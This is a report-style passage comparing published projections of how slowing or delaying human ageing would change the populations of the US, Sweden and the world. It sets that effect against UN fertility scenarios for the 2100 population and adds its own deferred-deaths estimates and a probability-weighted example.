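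Almost all the extra people are over 85 because lowering the slope reduces death rates by a larger proportion at older ages. A ten-year delay cuts every adult's ageing-related death rate to about 42% of its old level. Lowering the slope by a fifth leaves the rate at age 15 unchanged, but cuts it to 42% of its old level at about 65 and to 30% at 85. Slowed ageing therefore prevents fewer deaths than the delay among people under 65, which fits the slightly smaller number of people in that group.

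The effect on population is also limited by the 2050 date, because the treatment reaches full strength only in that year. Period life expectancy reflects this immediately, but the size of the population still reflects the higher death rates of earlier decades. There are about 4.8 million people at each year of age below 65, so by the rule N = B × e, a 3.4-year difference in life expectancy would eventually add about 16 million people. Less than half of that increase has occurred by 2050.

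Comparing these totals with the official ones would be misleading. The Social Security Administration, which runs the US state pension, expected 410.7 million people in 2050 and a life expectancy of 81.7 years. Life expectancy in the disease scenario is 4.5 years higher, but the total population is almost the same, with 18.5 million more people over 65 and 18.7 million fewer under 65. Longer life cannot explain the smaller number of younger people, so the two projections must differ in other ways.

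The baseline is also out of date. It assumes 2.1 children per woman, but American fertility was 1.63 in 2024. The country has about 3.6 million births a year, compared with about 4.6 million at the assumed rate. If that gap persisted, it would lower the 2050 population by some 26 million, over three times the difference between the two scenarios. Life expectancy was 78.4 years in 2023, while the scenarios project 82.3 and 83.4 by 2030.

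Olshansky and colleagues expected treatments that slow ageing to be available and fully effective before 2050. They also expected progress against single diseases to speed up, but Olshansky's 2024 study found a slowdown. The animal evidence that death rates can be made to rise more slowly with age also looks weaker since de Magalhães and colleagues checked 30 genetic changes in mice.

They avoided a common shortcut by phasing the benefits in, but they assumed that by 2050 every group of Americans would benefit equally and the country would have dealt with smoking and obesity. They call these assumptions optimistic.

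### Why slowing ageing adds more than curing a disease

Olshansky and colleagues calculated that lowering the slope of American death rates by 6.5% would reduce mortality as much as a cure for cancer. Curing cancer has a limited effect because most patients are old, and an old person who survives one disease is soon at risk from several others, which demographers call competing risks. A treatment that slowed ageing would lower all of these risks together.

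In 2013, Dana Goldman, one of Olshansky's co-authors, worked with another group to estimate the effects of delayed ageing in more detail in *Substantial Health and Economic Returns from Delayed Aging May Warrant a New Focus for Medical Research*. They simulated the health of older Americans up to 2060. Delayed ageing added 2.2 years to life expectancy, mostly in good health, and they valued the benefit at $7.1 trillion over 50 years. Progress against cancer or heart disease alone did less, because people spared one disease were still at risk from others.

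A gain of 2.2 years is far smaller than the 12.9 years between American life expectancy in 2000 and the slowed-ageing scenario for 2050. The term "delayed ageing" therefore does not imply a particular number of added years, even in two studies that share an author and a subject. Goldman's group also found that delayed ageing would greatly increase spending on state pensions unless the government raised the qualifying age.

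### Sweden without ageing

Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova projected how Sweden's population would change if ageing stopped in later life. They chose Sweden because its population records are unusually detailed and accurate. They started with the 2005 population of about 9.1 million and kept birth rates at that year's level of about 1.8 children per woman.

Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova's best-known result is that Sweden's population would grow by 22% over 100 years if nobody aged after 60, so that a 90-year-old had the same risk of death as a 60-year-old. In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, they explain that fertility is the key factor. With fewer than two children per woman, growth slows and the population approaches an upper limit.

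The explanation is correct but incomplete, because the geometric series has a high limit. If nobody ever died, Sweden's 2005 population and all its descendants would number about 27 million, three times the starting figure. The projected population stops growing far below that level because people who do not age still die. In the earlier Gompertz example, about 5.7 in every 1,000 people die each year at age 60. If that rate stayed constant, 43% of those 60-year-olds would be dead after a century.

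If people stopped ageing at 50 instead of 60, their death rate in the same example would be 2.4 per 1,000, and they would live on for an average of about 420 years instead of about 180. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010), in *Demographic consequences of defeating ageing*, projected this case over 50 years. They report a 35% increase, but also a rise in population from 9.1 to 13.3 million, which is 46%. A 35% rise would bring it to 12.3 million, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Either total is possible, because 50 years of births with no deaths would bring the population to about 14 million.

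Growth is therefore greater in this 50-year projection than in the 100-year one. This is due partly to the earlier start and partly to the shorter horizon. In the first decades, deaths are few and births are still close to their present number. Later, each generation is smaller than the last, and deaths accumulate among people who have stopped ageing.

Gavrilov and Gavrilova also suggested that the population might shrink if some people refused treatment for religious reasons or because of cost, inconvenience or fear of side effects. With constant birth and death rates and no migration, Sweden would have about 6 million people after a century without treatment, and 11.1 million with everyone treated. A treatment that acts only after age 60 hardly affects births, so with partial uptake the population would fall between these two figures in proportion to the share treated. By this rough calculation,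 it would end up below its 2005 level if fewer than about 60% of people took the treatment.

Even if only half the population took the treatment, Sweden would have 8.5 million people, fewer than in 2005 but 2.5 million more than without it. The 22% increase since 2005 understates the effect of stopping ageing, because that population would be about 85% larger than the 6 million people Sweden would otherwise have.

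Gavrilov and Gavrilova's baseline is two decades old. Sweden has since grown, largely through immigration, and has already added about three-quarters of the people they projected for a century without ageing. In *The future population of Sweden 2025-2070*, Statistics Sweden expects the population to increase by nearly 90,000, to 10.7 million, by 2030.

Sweden is also a poor stand-in for the world, which has a younger population and a fertility rate of 2.25 children per woman. Gavrilov and Gavrilova said in the interview that answering the question for the world would need a separate study with a range of fertility scenarios.

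Methuselah/SENS, a foundation that campaigns for treatments against ageing, supported the software for the Swedish projection. Fight Aging!'s *There is No Overpopulation* (2009) reprints the researchers' statement that they checked the software against traditional methods. The arithmetic is standard, and anyone with Swedish data could repeat it. The choice of a low-fertility country and the comparison with the past, instead of with a future in which people go on ageing, deserve more suspicion because both make the increase look small.

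### A world of negligible senescence

*Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence* (Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues, 2015) studied the whole world using International Futures, a University of Denver forecasting model that links population to economic growth, health, energy and food. The Pardee Institute, which runs the model, first had to add age groups above 100 and allow for life expectancies of up to 200 years.

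The treatment in this study arrives in 2020 and spreads evenly across the world over 20 years. *A World Without Aging*, a video script from the advocacy group Lifespan.io, describes the details. Deaths from almost every disease except mental illness fall nearly to zero. Deaths from accidents and injuries also fall substantially, on the reasoning that a society that had defeated ageing would put more effort into preventing other deaths. Women can have children at any age.

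| Scenario | Children per woman in 2100 | World population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, ordinary ageing | 1.9 | 10.1 billion |
| Negligible senescence, low fertility | 1.0 | 11.6 billion |
| Negligible senescence, medium fertility | 1.9 | 14.8 billion |
| Negligible senescence, high fertility | 3.0 | about 20 billion |

The population totals match the conclusions of Hughes and colleagues, as quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence*. Only the medium scenario isolates the effect of stopping ageing, because it has the same fertility as the base case. Its population is 4.7 billion (47%) larger than the base case's and is still growing in 2100. The low-fertility total reflects both the end of ageing, which increases the population, and lower fertility, which reduces it.

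The medium scenario's 14.8 billion is about 2.5 billion below the total if nobody died between 2020 and 2100. The Wittgenstein Centre's central scenario has about 9.5 billion births in that period, which, added to the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, would make about 17 billion without deaths. Lifespan.io's own rough estimates are similar, at a little over 17 billion if deaths from ageing had ended overnight in 2020 and just under 19 billion if all deaths had. The difference leaves room for deaths during the 20-year rollout and from the causes that remain.

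Hughes and colleagues give reasons why fertility could rise or fall. A longer fertile life could lead to more births, while governments might try to limit births if the population were rising fast. People who expected to stay healthy might also feel less need for children to look after them. But the fertility values of 1.0 and 3.0 were chosen to show a range, and no experience of longer life supports either.

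The study's weakest assumption is that everyone would be treated, which its own cost estimates undermine. Hughes and colleagues found that treating everyone would be infeasible even in the richest countries if each added year of healthy life cost $10,000. At $5,000, the price they mostly assumed, rich countries could afford to treat everyone and would later save more on treating disease than they had spent. Poor and middle-income countries would struggle, even if the price were cut by up to 95% in the poorest ones.

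Existing medicine gives some idea of how unevenly benefits spread. Death rates in China and Bangladesh could fall to Japan's without any new drug. Gietel-Basten and colleagues calculate that if this happened immediately, China would have 85 million more people in 2050 and Bangladesh 15 million more.

The scenario's 2020 start date has also passed. If the rollout began in 2035 instead, another 15 years of deaths at roughly 70 million a year would lower the 2100 total by about a billion people. Hughes and colleagues wanted to see what would follow from a fast and universal end to ageing, and did not present their scenario as a likely future.

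The SENS Foundation commissioned the study, and Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2014) delivered it as a final report. The foundation's best-known scientist was Aubrey de Grey, who made the argument about famines and the weather. He wrote in an editorial that population growth after such treatments arrive "only rather modestly exceeds" the base case. In a post on a calorie-restriction forum, Pomerleau (2015) doubted that this was a fair summary.

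Pomerleau's argument is the stronger one. The 15% increase in the low-fertility scenario, which might count as modest, requires women to have half as many children as in the base case. Hughes and colleagues themselves write that populations would "surge". Their study also includes results that a campaign for life extension would probably not have wanted, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide above 600 parts per million and little progress against hunger. The sponsorship is therefore a better reason to distrust de Grey's summary than to distrust the projection.

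### Twenty more years from 2050

Kuruc and Manley consider a smaller change, a treatment that delays age-related decline by 20 years. In a footnote, they estimate that if everyone received it in 2050, the world population would peak around 2100. Their baseline, the UN's 2022 revision, has the peak in 2086.

Twenty extra years of life postpone the peak by only about 14 years. A population peaks when the number of births falls to the number of deaths. If the treatment delays every death by 20 years, the people who die in 2086 are those who would otherwise have died in 2066. They are fewer than would otherwise have died in 2086, because the number of deaths rises through the century, so births still exceed deaths in 2086 and the population keeps growing. But births are also falling, so they reach the number of delayed deaths before the full 20 years have passed.

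After that, the decline resumes. Kuruc and Manley count the larger population as a benefit of the treatment, since they think it makes people richer. They give no population total for 2100 and no variants with different fertility. The UN's 2024 revision moved the original peak to 2084, so the same estimate would now probably fall slightly before 2100.

They assume that everyone takes up the treatment in a single year. This is the most favourable assumption possible, and they do not expect it to hold. They write that such treatments would almost certainly go to wealthy people first. A slower rollout would spread the additional people over a longer period and lower the peak, though not necessarily make it earlier.

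### A forecast for 2030

An older forecast shows how quickly such dates can prove wrong. In February 2006, Shripad Tuljapurkar, a biologist at Stanford University, estimated that between 2010 and 2030 the most common age at death would rise from about 80 to 100 if treatments for ageing were widely used. *Increased life span may up economic woes* (2006) quotes his warning that the world's population would then increase dramatically from 8 billion.

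If the usual age at death rose by 20 years over 20 years, it would rise as fast as people aged, and deaths from old age would almost cease for those two decades. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so this could add at most 1.2 billion people by 2030.

More than four-fifths of the projection period is over, and no treatment for ageing is in widespread use. The world population has still passed 8 billion through ordinary growth.

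Tuljapurkar made the forecast conditional on treatments arriving, so its failure is not evidence against his arithmetic. The forecast failed because it supposed that such treatments might be in general use within a few years of 2006, and they were not. Olshansky and colleagues, and later Hughes and colleagues, also chose start dates within a couple of decades of when they wrote.

### Older people in a younger population

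Whether longer life makes a population older depends on how one defines old. The usual conclusion is that it does, and all of these projections have more people over 65 or 85. Sanderson and Scherbov (2015), in *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging*, argue for counting the years people have left instead of the years they have lived. They call someone old once remaining life expectancy at their age is 15 years or less. French women reached that threshold at age 58.4 in 1900, 64.8 in 1956 and 74.6 in 2012.

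The evenly spread population from earlier, in which everyone dies at 80, helps explain their title. People over 65 are 15/80 of the total, or 19%, and they are also the people with 15 years or less to live. If everyone lived to 100, the share over 65 would rise to 35%, but the share within 15 years of death would fall to 15%, because that group would still span 15 years of age in a larger population.

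Sanderson and Scherbov tested this with projections for 39 European countries from 2013 to 2050. They varied only the rise in life expectancy, using none, half of the expected rise or all of it. In Germany, the full rise brings the share of people aged 65 and over to 32.9% in 2050, compared with 27.8% if life expectancy stands still. By their own definition, the share who are old falls slightly, from 20.5% to 19.7%. (Their text gives 23.7% and 19.9% for the same two cases, but the direction is the same.)

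The median age shows the effect more clearly and requires no threshold. With the full rise in life expectancy, the median age of German women is 52.6 in 2050, compared with 49.3 without it. But a woman of 52.6 in 2050 could expect to live as many more years as a woman of 45.6 could in 2013. By that measure, German women as a group would be slightly younger than in 2013, when their median age was 46.5.

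These scenarios assume only ordinary progress, so they are not projections of slowed ageing. But applying the same definition of old age to the MacArthur figures reverses which scenario has more old people. In the slowed-ageing scenario, an average 85-year-old has 15.7 years left, so old age begins after 85 and fewer than 34.7 million Americans have reached it. In the disease scenario, old age begins at about 79 and roughly 45 million have reached it, although fewer people are over 65 than in the slowed-ageing scenario.

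The definition's weakness for assessing treatments of ageing is that it counts the years people have left without considering their health. A drug that kept frail people alive for longer would raise the threshold and make the population appear younger, just as a drug that kept them fit would. Sanderson and Scherbov defend their measure by arguing that health, dependence and the cost of care follow the time left before death more closely than they follow age. That has been roughly true of past progress, but it would need to be checked for a new treatment.

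### The projections compared

These projections all use a number of children per woman set in advance, as Davoudpour and Davis's formula does. The Silver Linings simulation moves childbearing to later ages as life lengthens, but none of these projections do.

| Study | Population and period | Change in mortality | Children per woman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshansky and colleagues | US, 2000–2050 | Ageing-related deaths ten years later by 2050 | 2.1 | 410.5 million |
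| Olshansky and colleagues | US, 2000–2050 | Slope 20% lower by 2050 | 2.1 | 417.9 million |
| Gavrilov and Gavrilova | Sweden, 50 years from 2005 | No ageing after 50 | About 1.8 | 35% or 46% above 2005 |
| Gavrilov and Gavrilova | Sweden, 100 years from 2005 | No ageing after 60 | About 1.8 | 22% above 2005 |
| Hughes and colleagues | World, to 2100 | Almost no deaths from disease, phased in 2020–2040 | 1.9 | 14.8 billion (base case 10.1) |
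| Hughes and colleagues | World, to 2100 | The same | 1.0 | 11.6 billion |
| Hughes and colleagues | World, to 2100 | The same | 3.0 | About 20 billion |
| Kuruc and Manley | World, from 2050 | 20 more years for everyone | UN 2022 path | Peak around 2100, not 2086 |

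## How far each assumption moves the world population in 2100

The published projections of slowed ageing cover different places and periods and assume different birth rates, so we cannot tell from them whether a few more years of life or a few more children would change the world total more. A fair comparison has to use one projection and change one assumption at a time. The UN's medium scenario, with 10.2 billion people in 2100, is the obvious place to start.

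### Where the expected growth comes from

The UN Population Division uses comparisons of this kind to divide future growth among its causes, following a method that Kirill Andreev, Vladimíra Kantorová and John Bongaarts set out in a 2013 UN technical paper. The Division starts with the momentum scenario, in which all growth comes from the age structure. It then lets death rates fall as expected and attributes the additional people to lower mortality. Next it changes fertility from the replacement level to the expected level and attributes the resulting change in the total to fertility. It adds migration last, which contributes nothing to the world total.

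The Division attributes 19% of world population growth up to 2054 to falling death rates. That share is roughly 340 million people. Nearly all the rest of the growth comes from the age structure.

The causes of population growth and decline vary by country. In the 126 countries and areas that will probably still be growing in 2054, fertility above replacement accounts for more than a fifth of the growth, according to the UN Population Division. In 18 others, an old age structure is the main cause of decline, and their populations would keep shrinking for decades even if fertility recovered strongly. Immigration is the main source of growth in 52 countries and areas, including the United States.

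A cause's share of expected growth is a poor guide to how much an error in estimating it would change the projected population. Fertility contributes little only because high rates in some countries offset low rates in others. If the world average turned out half a child per woman higher, the total would be much larger. The age structure contributes most of the growth but is fairly certain, because it depends on people who are already alive.

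### Half a child more or fewer

In the UN's high-fertility scenario, fertility in every country is higher than in the medium scenario by 0.25 children per woman in 2024–2028, 0.4 in the next five years and 0.5 from 2034 on. In the low-fertility scenario, it is lower by the same amounts. Nater (2024), in *UN population scenarios*, reports 14.4 billion people in 2100 for the high scenario and just under 7 billion for the low one, a gap of about 7.4 billion. In 2050 the gap is only 1.5 billion, because few of the additional children have had children of their own by then.

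Each change of 0.1 child per woman moves the population in 2100 by about 0.74 billion people, a tenth of the gap. An increase adds somewhat more people (0.84 billion) than a decrease removes (0.64 billion), because the additional children later have children of their own.

Neither scenario is likely. The UN's 2022 revision gave a 95% interval of 8.9 to 12.4 billion for 2100, and both scenarios fall well outside it. They require every country to miss its central path in the same direction for more than 70 years, whereas in the UN's simulations some countries end up above their central path and others below. Even within this interval, the timing of population decline varies widely. Lu notes in *When Will the Global Population Start to Shrink?* that births still exceed deaths in 2100 at the upper edge, while at the lower edge the decline could start around 2060.

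Smaller changes in fertility also matter. If girls under 18 stopped having children, the world would have 9.8 billion people in 2100, about 0.4 billion fewer than in the medium scenario, although these births are only 3.5% of all births today. In another scenario, birth rates below age 20 fall by 20% a year until they are very low, and the population in 2100 is 9.4 billion. If half of the avoided births happen ten years later instead, it is 9.7 billion.

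Holding each country's fertility at its 2024 rate leads to rapid population growth, because women in high-fertility countries become a growing share of the world's mothers. If 100 women have 1.5 children each and another 100 have 3 each, the average is 2.25. The next generation has about 73 mothers in the first group and 146 in the second, so at the same rates the average rises to 2.5.

For a rough estimate of the world total, suppose 1.2 billion people live in countries with 4.3 children per woman, about the level in sub-Saharan Africa, and 7 billion live in countries with 1.9. The first group almost doubles with each generation and reaches about 7 billion by 2100. If the second group stays near its present size, the world has about 14 billion people in 2100. Differences between countries within each group would push the total higher, for the same reason as in the example.

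### Adding years of life to the same projection

The estimates below for longer life are this report's own, not published projections. They use the deferred-deaths calculation. If a treatment delays every death by ten years, the extra people alive in 2100 are those who would otherwise have died in the 2090s.

This requires the number of deaths per year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts it at 63 million in 2025. The number for 2100 can be estimated from *UN World Population Projections* (Centre for Population, 2025), an Australian government summary, which gives a life expectancy of 81.7 years and growth of −0.1% for that year. When a population is this close to constant size, yearly deaths are roughly the population divided by life expectancy, so 10.2 billion people divided by 81.7 gives about 125 million deaths. If the yearly total rises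 in a straight line between the two dates, it increases by about 0.8 million each year.

The UN's breakdown of population growth provides a check. On the straight line, 87 million people die in 2054, when life expectancy is 4.1 years higher than in 2024. Delaying deaths by 4.1 years would add about 350 million people by then, close to the 340 million that the UN attributes to falling death rates. The match is partly luck, because some of the people saved are children who later become parents.

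The same method gives an estimate of 9.2 billion people in 2100 for the constant-mortality scenario, in which life expectancy does not rise by the expected 8.4 years. That is about 1 billion fewer people than with the rise, a difference equal to half of the net growth expected between now and 2100.

The next table shows how many billions of extra people would be alive in 2100 if life expectancy rose by more than the UN expects. In the rows for stretched life, only newborns gain the full number of years.

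| Treatment | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every death delayed, everyone treated by 2050 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Every death delayed, half the world treated by 2050 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Every death delayed, everyone treated in 2080 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Life stretched, everyone treated by 2050 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Life stretched, half the world treated by 2050 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
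| Life stretched, everyone treated in 2080 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If the treatment delays every death, the 2100 total is the same whether the treatment arrives in 2050 or 2080, because even a 20-year delay that starts in 2080 reaches its full effect by 2100. If the treatment stretches remaining life, arriving in 2080 instead of 2050 reduces its effect on the 2100 total by more than half. The mouse results for late treatment fit the first pattern better, but no one knows which would hold in people.

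The date the treatment arrives matters in both cases if the treatment spreads slowly. A treatment that delays deaths by ten years and reaches everyone at a steady pace over 40 years adds the full 1.2 billion people by 2100 if it arrives in 2050. If it arrives in 2080, a quarter of people have it by 2090 and half by 2100, so it adds about 0.45 billion.

### A tenth of a child and six years of life

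This table ranks the assumptions by how far each moves the total from 10.2 billion. The prediction interval comes from the 2022 revision, whose central figure was slightly higher.

| Assumption | Population in 2100, billions | Change, billions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a child more per woman | 14.4 | +4.2 | UN scenario |
| Fertility constant in each country | 14 or more | +4 or more | Rough estimate |
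| Half a child fewer per woman | just under 7 | −3.2 | UN scenario |
| Deaths delayed by 20 years for everyone | 12.5 | +2.3 | Deferred deaths |
| Top of the 95% interval | 12.4 | +2.2 | UN, 2022 |
| Bottom of the 95% interval | 8.9 | −1.3 | UN, 2022 |
| Deaths delayed by 10 years for everyone | 11.4 | +1.2 | Deferred deaths |
| Death rates constant | about 9.2 | −1.0 | Deferred deaths |
| Fast fall in teenage births | 9.4 | −0.8 | UN scenario |
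| 0.1 child more or fewer per woman | 10.9 or 9.5 | ±0.7 | UN scenarios, scaled |
| Deaths delayed by 5 years for everyone | 10.8 | +0.6 | Deferred deaths |
| No births before age 18 | 9.8 | −0.4 | UN scenario |
| Deaths delayed by 1 year for everyone | 10.3 | +0.1 | Deferred deaths |

A change of 0.1 in the total fertility rate therefore has the same effect on the world population in 2100 as about six extra years of life, if the treatment delays every death and reaches everyone. If the treatment instead stretches remaining life, the equivalent is about 11 extra years when it starts in 2050 and about 35 when it starts in 2080.

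This comparison favours fertility because the UN's variants start in 2024, decades before the treatment. If fertility also changed only in 2050, an extra 0.1 child per woman, on top of nearly two, would add 5% to the roughly 124 million births a year. Over 50 years that comes to about 0.3 billion more children, who would have about 0.1 billion children of their own by 2100. The total of 0.4 billion equals the effect of three to four extra years of life, instead of six. In the following century, the effect of fertility would again grow faster than that of longer life.

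The two effects are roughly additive this century. Most people who would die in the 2080s and 2090s are already alive, so their number hardly depends on future fertility. A 20-year delay would raise the low-fertility total from 7.0 to 9.3 billion and the high-fertility total from 14.4 to 16.7 billion. A delay of about 28 years would offset a drop in fertility of half a child per woman.

### When a treatment might arrive

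Forecasts such as Tuljapurkar's have a poor record, and researchers on ageing disagree about how long people can live. In 2000 Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone then alive would reach 150 by 2150. The bet concerns only one person, so Austad could win even if average lifespans barely changed.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He thinks this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. His precedents are the near doubling of life expectancy in the 20th century and some drugs that have lengthened the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

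If such a treatment reached everyone in 2035, it would change the 2100 population about as much as the fertility variants do. Doubling everyone's remaining life from that year would add about 3.6 billion people by 2100, for a total of 13.8 billion. If every death were delayed by 75 years, nobody would die for the rest of the century, and the total would reach about 16.6 billion.

The first precedent is weak because much of the 20th-century gain in life expectancy came from preventing deaths among the young. With death rates that double every eight years of age, adding 75 years of life would require adult death rates to fall to about 1/660 of their present level. Medicine could hardly achieve that one disease at a time, so the claim depends on a treatment that changes ageing itself. The rodent precedent is more relevant, but the gain in rats was 25–50%, short of a doubling, and the percentage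 may be smaller in longer-lived animals.

Testing is the other difficulty, because a trial that counts deaths needs thousands of participants and about five years, even if AI finds candidate drugs much faster. Amodei recognises this problem and suggests that the field may most need reliable biomarkers of ageing, but nobody has yet validated one in people. A treatment within a decade would therefore need either a validated biomarker or regulators willing to approve it before anyone had shown that it lengthens life.

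### How fast it might spread

Many people may not want the treatment. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of American adults, reported in *Living to 120 and Beyond*, 56% said they would not want a treatment that let them live to 120, and 38% said they would. About two-thirds thought most other people would want it. Answers about an imaginary treatment are weak evidence of what people would do if their doctors offered a real one and their friends were taking it.

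Statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, are a more useful comparison, because healthy people take them for decades to prevent heart attacks and strokes they may never have. The first statin went on sale in the United States in 1987, and by 2011–2012 about a quarter of Americans aged 40 and over were taking one, according to the US National Center for Health Statistics. Use is much lower in poorer countries, even though statins are now cheap. A 2022 study of 41 low- and middle-income countries in *The Lancet Global Health* found that statins were used by only about 8% of people who qualified because of their risk of heart disease or stroke, and by about 22% of people who already had heart disease or had had a stroke.

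Vaccines can spread much faster. Mass vaccination against COVID-19 began in December 2020, and within about two years roughly 70% of the world's people had received at least one dose, though the share was closer to a third in low-income countries. Governments paid for those doses during an emergency, and people needed only a few injections. A one-off treatment for ageing might spread as quickly, but a daily pill would more likely spread as statins did, so "half the world by 2050" is an optimistic assumption for a pill.

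### Chance, size and uptake together

The average effect of a possible treatment is a product:

average extra people = chance that it works × years added × share of people reached × deaths per year

Each factor below one shrinks the result. The next table illustrates this with invented inputs, not forecasts. In this example, a treatment that delays deaths has a 40% chance of arriving in time to take full effect by 2100. If it does, it has a 60% chance of adding 3 years, a 30% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of adding 20. It is equally likely to reach a quarter or three-quarters of the people who would otherwise die late in the century. This share also stands in for the arrival date, because an earlier arrival makes the higher share more plausible.

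| Outcome | Chance | Extra people in 2100, millions | Chance × extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment in time | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 years, a quarter reached | 12% | 93 | 11 |
| 3 years, three-quarters reached | 12% | 278 | 33 |
| 10 years, a quarter reached | 6% | 302 | 18 |
| 10 years, three-quarters reached | 6% | 907 | 54 |
| 20 years, a quarter reached | 2% | 584 | 12 |
| 20 years, three-quarters reached | 2% | 1,751 | 35 |

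The probability-weighted average effect on the 2100 population is about 160 million people, or 1.6% of the projected total. Changing fertility by 0.02 children per woman would have about the same effect. The most likely outcome is no effect, and the largest effect is more than ten times the average. Effects above 500 million have a combined probability of 10% but account for over 60% of the average.

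Doubling the chance that a treatment works would double the average but not change the largest outcome. The table also assumes that uptake doesn't depend on how many years a treatment adds, which is doubtful because people would be keener on 20 extra years than on three. If every 20-year treatment reached three-quarters of people and every three-year treatment only a quarter, the average would hardly change, but the chance of 1.75 billion extra people would double to 4%.

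Adding these outcomes to the UN's prediction interval widens it by only about 6%. The UN's 2022 interval corresponds to a standard deviation, or typical error, of about 0.9 billion people, and the treatment outcomes have one of about 0.33 billion. Independent uncertainties combine through their squares, so the larger one accounts for most of the total, which is √(0.9² + 0.33²), or about 0.96 billion.

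The upper tail changes much more. Under the 2022 interval, the chance of more than 12.4 billion people in 2100 is 2.5%. Adding the invented treatment outcomes raises that chance to about 4.5%, assuming the upper half of the interval follows a bell curve.

The UN's simulations are not designed to capture this kind of extreme outcome. They link errors in projected fertility between countries that share a border, a region or a former colonial ruler, so several countries can deviate from the central projection together. The UN Population Division adds no such link for life expectancy. An effective treatment for ageing would raise life expectancy above the projected path in many countries at once, so the errors would add up instead of cancelling out.
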